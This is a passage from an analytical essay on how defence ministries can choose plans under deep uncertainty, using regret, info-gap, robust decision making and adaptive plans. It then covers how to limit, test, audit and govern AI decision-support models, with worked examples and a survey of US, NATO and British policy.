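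But ignoring probabilities means that whoever writes the list of futures can determine the result. Suppose somebody adds a fourth future, a much larger invasion that overruns half-strength defences. Preparing for invasion costs 40 in that future, preparing for sabotage 120 and splitting 105. The largest regret from splitting rises to 65, which is more than the 60 from preparing for invasion, so the recommendation changes to preparing for invasion. This happens even if the chance of the larger invasion is one in a million.

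In another approach, *info-gap*, the ministry sets the largest loss it can accept and chooses the plan that can tolerate the most error in the model without exceeding that loss. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) applied this approach to defence spending. They concluded that when the likelihood of war is extremely uncertain, a rule of this kind will usually be preferable to maximising expected utility, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss.

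Suppose the ministry can accept an expected loss of 40. Preparing for invasion stays within that limit unless the model has overestimated the probability of a conventional attack, and underestimated that of a hybrid one, by more than 34 percentage points. Splitting can tolerate an error of 45 points in the direction that hurts it most, which is underestimating the probability of a combined attack. If the ministry can accept a loss of only 30, splitting exceeds the limit even when the model is right, while preparing for invasion tolerates an error of 20 points. The preferred plan changes at a limit of just under 39, so the minister has to decide what loss she can accept before she sees the results. The method also measures errors from the model's own forecast, so it gives little protection if that forecast was worthless.

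### Robust decision making

An analyst can do all this on paper with three plans and three futures, but real plans depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. The American research organisation RAND developed *robust decision making* to handle them. The method is meant for what Lempert (2020) calls deep uncertainty, when the people involved do not know or cannot agree how likely different futures are or what their actions will lead to.

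The method grew out of an argument at RAND over computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. Supporters of robust decision making reply that the sceptics should have asked whether the simulations could help Britain choose which forces to send and how to use them.

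Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as running the analysis "backward", because it begins with a plan instead of a forecast. It has four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, the plans open to them and the things they are unsure about. They also agree on what would count as failure.
2. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record how each plan performs.
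3. They use statistical software to search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. This step is known as *scenario discovery*.
4. The decision-makers compare what they would gain and give up under each plan. They then choose one, or return to the first step with an improved plan.

A southern California water agency's 2005 plan took no account of climate change, so in 2007 RAND tested it on 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's own performance. The plan failed in 120 of them, meaning its costs were at least 20 per cent higher than the agency's best estimate. Three of six uncertain quantities explained the failures, but only in combination: rainfall at least 10 per cent lower, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the share of rain that soaked into underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported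 water.

The plan's 120 failures make up 60 per cent of the runs, but that share depends on which combinations the analysts chose to run, so it is not the probability that the plan would fail. Such a count can be misleading. In the ministry's example, varying the three probabilities in steps of one percentage point gives 5,151 combinations, and splitting beats preparing for invasion in about 77 per cent of them. But if the model's forecast is right, preparing for invasion has the lower expected loss. A stress test should identify the conditions under which a plan fails, and people should then debate how likely those conditions are.

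RAND also used the method on a question that involved both an adversary and politicians. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses. Before Congress renewed the scheme in 2007, two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without the scheme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the results depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The scheme saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. Lempert and colleagues reported that the agencies would have reached a different answer if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

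The insurance study shows that analysts can sometimes give useful advice without predicting what politicians will do. But the people who developed the method also wrote the account of its success. Neither case shows that outcomes were better than they would have been with ordinary analysis. The water agency's results, for example, are costs in a computer model that runs to 2030.

Armed forces have considered the method mainly for long-term planning. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied it to choosing a mix of munitions, and *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019) recommended it for deciding what the US Air Force should develop. Planners can spend months on such questions. A minister with an hour to respond to troops on the border has no time for such a study, but her staff can test the standing plans beforehand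 and give her a one-page list of the conditions under which each plan fails.

### Plans that change when the evidence does

The water agency improved its results most by making its plan adaptive. RAND tested a version in which the agency compared expected supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. This cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra early measures. That plan failed in 25 cases.

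The ministry could do something similar by preparing for invasion now and switching to the split plan if signs of sabotage appear. Suppose the signs appear in time before 60 per cent of hybrid and combined attacks, and also appear by mistake before 10 per cent of conventional ones. If switching is free, the average losses are:

- conventional attack: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 35 = 12.5
- hybrid attack: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 35 = 53
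- combined attack: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51

With the model's probabilities, the adaptive plan has an expected loss of 16.45, only slightly more than the 16 from preparing for invasion and never switching, and it cuts the largest average regret from 60 to 33. If combined attacks are ruled out, the adaptive plan beats all three fixed plans when the chance of a hybrid attack is between about 8 and 56 per cent, so the minister can be much less certain about that chance and still choose well.

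These figures hold only if the ministry can retrain guards and move equipment quickly. If that takes six months, a sign that appears a week before the attack comes too late to act on. The neighbour may also fake the signs to draw troops away from the border, or hide them, in which case the loss from a hybrid attack goes back up to 80.

### A separate estimate of the harm from being wrong

In its 1990 report describing the Soviet warning model VRYAN, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also proposed a way to present unlikely but dangerous possibilities to political leaders. It recommended that intelligence estimates on matters of national survival set out each major interpretation of the evidence, with a rough probability, such as "two to one", and a separate assessment of the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting that interpretation.

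The Board gave three possible interpretations of Soviet behaviour in 1984: Soviet leaders were spreading propaganda to slow the American military build-up, they were exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle or a failing economy, or they really feared a nuclear first strike. The Board disagreed with analysts who thought real fear the least likely, but accepted that they could reasonably have thought so at the time. Still, wrongly dismissing real fear would have been much more dangerous than wrongly dismissing the other explanations, because the United States might then have held provocative exercises or moved forces in ways that alarmed Soviet leaders.

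The Board thought that the opposite mistake, believing that Soviet leaders were afraid when they were not, was unlikely to increase the risk of war. That may be so, but a full assessment would also include other harm the mistake could have done. If the talk of war was propaganda, a government that held back its new missiles in response would have given the Soviet Union what it wanted.

Calculating an expected loss merges probability and harm into one number. The Board's format keeps them apart, so a minister can dispute the odds without also disputing the harm. In the invented example, the harm from wrongly rejecting a scenario is the regret from the plan that ignores it:

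| Scenario | Rough chance | Harm from wrongly rejecting it | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Nine in ten | 80, if the ministry prepares only for sabotage | Ammunition moving to the border, cancelled leave |
| Hybrid attack | One in twenty | 60, if it prepares only for invasion | Ships lingering over cables, strangers paid to photograph depots |
| Combined attack | One in twenty | 15, if it prepares only for invasion | Signs of both in the same month |

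The last column follows another of the Board's recommendations, which came from a 1983 review of earlier intelligence failures. The reviewers wanted every estimate to list future developments that could change its main judgements or the odds. They had found that analysts were too attached to single forecasts and slow to revise early judgements when new evidence required it. The Board complained that the 1984 estimates lacked such a list.

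Listing several scenarios is not enough to test a recommendation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board acknowledged that the 1984 estimates had included alternatives, but said their writers had explained away facts that did not fit the scenario they preferred. Explaining facts away is harder for analysts who have written down in advance what would change their minds. Their list should include signs that count against each scenario as well as for it. In Operation RYAN, by contrast, Soviet officers were sent to look for signs of an attack, and they found many.

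The Board stressed that it did not want bland estimates that hid what the analysts believed. It also thought nothing would change unless political leaders insisted on the new format. Its proposal was a judgement based on one episode, and it offered no evidence that leaders would make better decisions with the new format.

### Simulated and synthetic data

When past cases are scarce, developers can also make new ones. *Simulated data* come from a program that applies stated rules to calculate outcomes, such as how far a missile flies or how quickly a battalion runs out of fuel. *Synthetic data* imitate existing records. Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed that Britain and the United States eventually build a warning platform that combines real and synthetic data, then runs thousands of simulations to find different ways a conflict might begin. They wanted the two countries to fix their underlying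 data first and expected the project to be expensive.

Stress-testing works better for some subjects than for others, as *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains. Engineers understand the physics of missiles, tanks and ships, and can compare a simulation with a test firing. Nobody can run a trial war to check whether a simulated government surrenders when a real one would. Citing a 2022 literature review, the paper reports that few tactical or operational models outside physics have been adequately validated. These models may still be accurate, but a buyer has little evidence that they are. Models of national leaders are unlikely to have a better record, because leaders' behaviour is harder to test than that of battalions.

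An algorithm that imitated the record of Gaza before October 2023 would only produce more months without a mass ground assault. A developer could instead add an assault to 1 per cent of the invented months, but a forecaster trained on them would then estimate the monthly risk at 1 per cent, which is the developer's own assumption. Running a simulation many times can make such an assumption look like a precise finding. If a simulation gives a 30 per cent chance that sabotage stops the railways, a million runs narrow the margin of error to about 0.1 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation between runs, not errors in the simulation's rules.

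Invented data are more useful for showing what follows from an assumption than for estimating how likely the assumption is to be true. The ministry can run the same simulation with a monthly risk of 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent and see whether the best plan changes. If the same plan is best at all three levels, nobody has to settle which level is right. A developer who mixes invented cases into the training data should label them and report the model's test scores on real cases only.

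### Scenarios drawn from the same history

One objection to stress-testing is that the people who choose the scenarios have learned from the same wars as the model. If they have never imagined an attack by paraglider, they will not include one.

Lempert accepts much of this. His list of faults in expert-written scenarios includes bias, vulnerability to surprise and failure to choose the most useful small set. He recommends deriving scenarios from the analysis instead of choosing them at the start. Scenario discovery does this by searching thousands of combinations, including ones that no expert would have picked. In the water study, three changes were harmful only when they occurred together.

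But the software can only combine assumptions that somebody has put into the model. No number of runs could have shown that the water agency's plan was vulnerable to climate change until RAND added climate to the list of uncertainties. Likewise, if a ministry's model leaves out undersea cables, none of its runs can show what happens when one is cut.

*Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War, relies less on precedent. Planners mark every assumption in a written plan that, if wrong, would make the plan fail. They then ask which of these could fail during the plan's lifetime, how to make that less likely, and what they would do if it happened anyway. A plan to defend the border may assume that the railways run, that fuel is available and that the minister can reach her generals. Planners can work out what happens if the fuel depots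 are lost without knowing whether the cause will be a missile, a drone or an arsonist.

An Israeli planner could usefully have asked what would happen if the cameras and automatic guns along the Gaza border all failed at once, without having to imagine how Hamas would disable them. In hindsight it is easy to pick out the reliability of those defences as an assumption to test, but a long plan may rest on hundreds of assumptions. The officers who dismissed Hamas's written plan might also have dismissed this possibility, but they would have had to explain what else would protect the border.

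Planners can still overlook an assumption that seems too obvious to write down, so people from outside the ministry should review the list. A red team can add its own scenarios. After each addition, analysts should recalculate the results and tell the minister if the new scenario changes which plan comes out best, as the larger invasion did in the example.

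## Deciding what the model may settle

After the tests, red-team exercises and scenario runs, the ministry should write terms of use that list the decisions the model may settle, the decisions it may only inform, and the changes after which staff must stop using it. A high test score is not enough to draw up these lists, because the same model can be safe to follow in one job and dangerous in another.

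### Four questions about the decision

Before letting a model settle a decision, a defence ministry should ask how often the decision comes up, how soon anyone learns whether it was right, whether people can reverse a mistake, and whether an adversary gains by being unpredictable. The answers differ sharply for three tasks that the ministry might give to a model.

| | Forecasting supplies | Monthly conflict warning | Using force first |
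|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Daily, at every depot | Monthly, for every country | Perhaps once in decades |
| Feedback | Within days | Months, or years for rare outbreaks | Partial at best |
| Reversing a mistake | Usually easy | Easy for a needless review, impossible for a missed attack | Impossible |
| Adversary's gain from surprise | Small until fighting starts | Large | Very large |
| What the model may settle | Routine orders within set limits | Which countries get extra attention | Nothing |

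Forecasting fuel for 100 depots produces 3,000 forecasts in a 30-day month. If 5 per cent of them are badly wrong, the ministry knows the error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, assuming the errors are independent. It can then work out whether a human check is worth having. The model should settle the order when

c > rL

A check is worth making when it costs less than the loss from an error multiplied by the share of checks that catch one. Suppose a check costs 10 and catches one bad order in 100, and a bad order costs 500. The check saves only 5 on average, so the officer's time is better used elsewhere. The model still needs limits, because one that learned from peacetime use will underestimate how much a brigade uses in battle. It might be allowed to place orders between half and one and a half times the usual amount, and pass anything outside that range to an officer.

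For conflict warning, L is enormous and r is hard to measure. An alarm that is right 3 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, is still good enough to decide something small, such as whether an analyst spends a week on a country. It should only add countries to the watch list. Removing a country because its estimated risk is low would mean relying on the model where it has the least evidence.

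A government that strikes first may never learn whether the other side was going to attack, so even many such decisions would teach a model little. The model can supply facts that people can check, such as the number of launchers in a photograph. Ministers should set out their own options before they see the model's.

In a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the political scientist Benjamin Zala recommends assessing the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in nuclear launch orders. He also recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. He would encourage using them to calculate how to evade an incoming attack, for example.

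### Reliability and fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, Pfaff (2026) arrives at a similar division by asking what could justify trust in a model. If a model labels a vehicle as a tank, an operator can in principle check the picture, so a record of accuracy is a good reason to trust it. Nobody can check a plan or an estimate of enemy intent in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a false pattern in the data can succeed.

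Pfaff uses a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between a *puzzle*, which has a right answer that more data can help to find, and a *mystery*, which has no objectively correct solution. The distinction is too sharp for conflict warning. A neighbouring state's intentions may be a mystery, but analysts can still forecast whether it will attack within three months, and they can score hundreds of such forecasts against what happened.

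He also takes up an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and wary staff catch 80 per cent of its errors, so errors go unnoticed in 2 per cent of cases. An improved version is wrong in only 4 per cent of cases, but the staff have relaxed and catch only 30 per cent of its errors, so errors go unnoticed in 2.8 per cent of cases. If the staff still caught 60 per cent, that figure would fall to 1.6 per cent and the improved version would be safer. The ministry therefore has to test the model and its users together.

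Pfaff proposes instead judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its environment. Commanders would ask whether the system presents relevant facts clearly and helps people form plausible explanations of the present situation, and whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations. They would repeat these questions in every decision cycle and watch for drift. In a longer study, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), he also warns that trusting output because it agrees with experience reinforces existing biases. For example, the Israeli officers who dismissed Hamas's attack plan would probably have trusted a model that dismissed it too.

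Fit is a useful standard for a warning office or a long campaign, where staff go through the cycle many times. Pfaff compares it to hunting, in which a predator can miss some of its prey and survive. A government that starts a war by mistake can't go back and repeat the cycle, so fit helps least with the most serious decision, whether to start a war. The article also includes no experiment showing that units that monitor fit make better decisions than units that monitor accuracy.

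### Evidence that people over-trust machines

The best-known laboratory evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all could read gauges that were always right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

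The participants were students with nothing at stake, and ministers usually have more than a few seconds to decide. But ministers often have nothing like the accurate gauges to check an estimate against, so a wrong estimate should be harder to catch.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice described as coming from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, a one-day introductory course could increase their trust in AI without improving their judgement. However, participants' knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain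 the pattern, and trained officers may behave differently from members of the public.

A ministry can run its own version of this trial by giving one group of officers a file with a wrong model estimate attached, giving another group the same file without the estimate, and comparing their conclusions. About 25 officers in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the gap between 41 and 3 per cent, but detecting a smaller effect would require larger groups.

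### Working rules and how they fail

Every estimate should include the base rate, the number of similar past cases, the source and age of the main inputs, the model's version and the strongest evidence against the conclusion. Details like these tend to disappear as a report moves up the chain. When commanders read that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, nothing in the report's format showed that a chatbot had reached that conclusion. The software should therefore put the origin of a finding in its first line, and the minister's office should send back any finding that doesn't state its origin there.

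Some suppliers will refuse to reveal the number of similar cases, so the ministry has to secure the right to that information before it buys. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to Erskine's collection, recommends contracts that give a defence department a clear view of the data, the training process and the system's limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. Staff should check these records as they would any other claim, because a language model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

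The model should abstain when its inputs are unlike anything in the training data, when an important source has stopped reporting, or when somebody asks a question outside its approved use. The screen should then show "no estimate", since users will read a blank or a zero as good news. Abstention can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 attacks occur in 1,000 cases, and the model abstains in 100 cases that include 15 of the attacks. It catches four of the remaining five, so the supplier reports a success rate of 80 per cent, even though the model has caught only four of the 20 attacks. The ministry will miss the 15 attacks on which the model abstained unless it has named someone to take over those cases within a fixed time.

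Any duty officer should be able to set an estimate aside without asking permission, but officers may hesitate because overruling the model and being wrong looks worse than following it and being wrong. The ministry can require a short written reason for accepting an estimate as well as for rejecting it. If nobody has overruled the model in 500 decisions, managers should find out whether officers are checking its estimates.

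Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that one named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, and that operators carefully review every target. The workload can make this rule a formality. At Maven's reported pace of about 340 targets a day, one ten-minute review per target would take 57 hours a day, which would require more than seven officers working eight-hour shifts. If the ministry has only two officers working those shifts, they can spend less than three minutes on each target.

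Use of the model should stop when the supplier replaces the underlying model, a data source changes, the alarm level leaks, the adversary adopts a new tactic, or attacks happen much more often than the estimates implied. People may fail to look for these changes. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

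An adversary that learns the rule for suspending the model may feed it strange data so that staff switch it off just before an attack. The ministry therefore needs a backup, even if it is only a chart of the usual risk for each country and a telephone list of specialists.

Analysts keep their skill by making their own forecasts, for instance by recording an estimate one week in four before they see the model's, and by running a few exercises with the system off. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, similarly recommends that the alliance keep rehearsed secondary systems for passing on information. Such practice is easy to cancel when work piles up, and staff cuts can make it useless. Pfaff reports that with AI, the team coordinating fire support in an American corps needed only 20 people for work that had taken significantly more during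 the Iraq War. If the software fails, those 20 may be too few to do the job by hand, even if they remember how.

### What law and policy require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover most decision support. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so separate software that ranks targets or advises on mobilisation falls outside it. The directive covers a weapon that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, but classes it as *semi-autonomous* and exempts it from review by senior officials.

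Even so, the ministry could borrow several of the directive's rules. Before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating the system. But the directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when officials would be most tempted to use an untested system.

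The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and put speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. The Pentagon was still revising the directive in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether the Pentagon has replaced it.

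Congress has gone further on decision support, although its deadlines are mostly still to come. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a team for assessing AI models of every kind, including those outside weapons. The law set these dates:

- 1 June 2026 for establishing the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on each type of application
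- 1 June 2027 for a standard assessment framework, with rules on performance, documentation, testing and how often to validate a model
- 1 January 2028 for assessing all "major" AI systems

A major system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations, planning or other departmental work, and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a strategic warning model that 40 analysts use does not, even if a president relies on it heavily. Section 1533 also does not require the Pentagon to withdraw a system that performs badly.

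NATO and British policy is broader but less specific. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use apply to AI in defence generally. They include accountability, traceability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off, but leave members to work out the details. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also covers more than weapons and promises human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times. JSP 936, a directive of November 2024, added procedures and made named senior officers responsible for AI across the armed forces and the ministry.

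UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, but such resolutions are not binding. The talks that might lead to a treaty concern lethal autonomous weapons. According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from the draft in September 2026, including one requiring a person to verify AI-identified targets before an attack.

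A state may also be legally responsible for a model's mistake. Deeks argues that using force because of an AI error will probably break international law unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. The law on this is undeveloped, but a government that ignored its own suspension rules would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

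### When delay costs lives

People make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but people overlooked this, and members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Human review would have needed more time to help in that case.

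Waiting for approval can also be deadly when missiles are already in the air. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate authority to commanders in advance for when time is very short, to avoid "decision paralysis". Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review. In one respect, shooting down incoming missiles is closer to supply forecasting than to starting a war, because crews can practise it thousands of times and see at once whether they hit.

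How much a ministry gains by acting quickly on a warning model's alarms depends on how often they are right. Suppose a review delays the response by a day, which adds a loss of 20 if the attack is real. Mobilising for a false alarm causes a loss of 5, and the review catches half of the false alarms without ever dismissing a real one. When 3 per cent of alarms are right, reviewing 100 of them adds losses of 3 × 20 = 60 and prevents losses of 97 × 0.5 × 5 = 242.5, so the ministry should review. Just after a war, when 91 per cent are right, reviewing 100 alarms adds losses of 1,820 and prevents losses of 22.5, so the ministry should mobilise at once. Reviewing reduces total losses only when fewer than about 11 per cent of alarms are right.

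If the response is to strike first, the harm from a false alarm might be 500 instead of 5. With the other numbers unchanged, skipping the review makes sense only if more than about 93 per cent of alarms are right, and no test described so far comes close to showing that for a first attack by a peaceful neighbour. Deeks also advises against replacing people unless the machine is more accurate, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

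AI might also prevent some human errors without deciding anything. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, writing in the same collection, suggest that it could help leaders notice when an opponent is acting out of fear and recognise their own part in causing that fear. They base this on thought experiments about crises such as Able Archer, so it remains a proposal. A minister could easily try it by asking a model for the interpretation of the neighbour's behaviour that attributes the most to fear, then giving the answer to her analysts.

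A government can save much of the same time without delegating decisions to a model. It can authorise commanders in advance to disperse aircraft, open shelters or guard fuel depots as soon as an alarm sounds. Commanders can reverse all of these steps the next day. Some could still look threatening to a neighbouring state, which is a reason to rehearse them openly when tensions are low.
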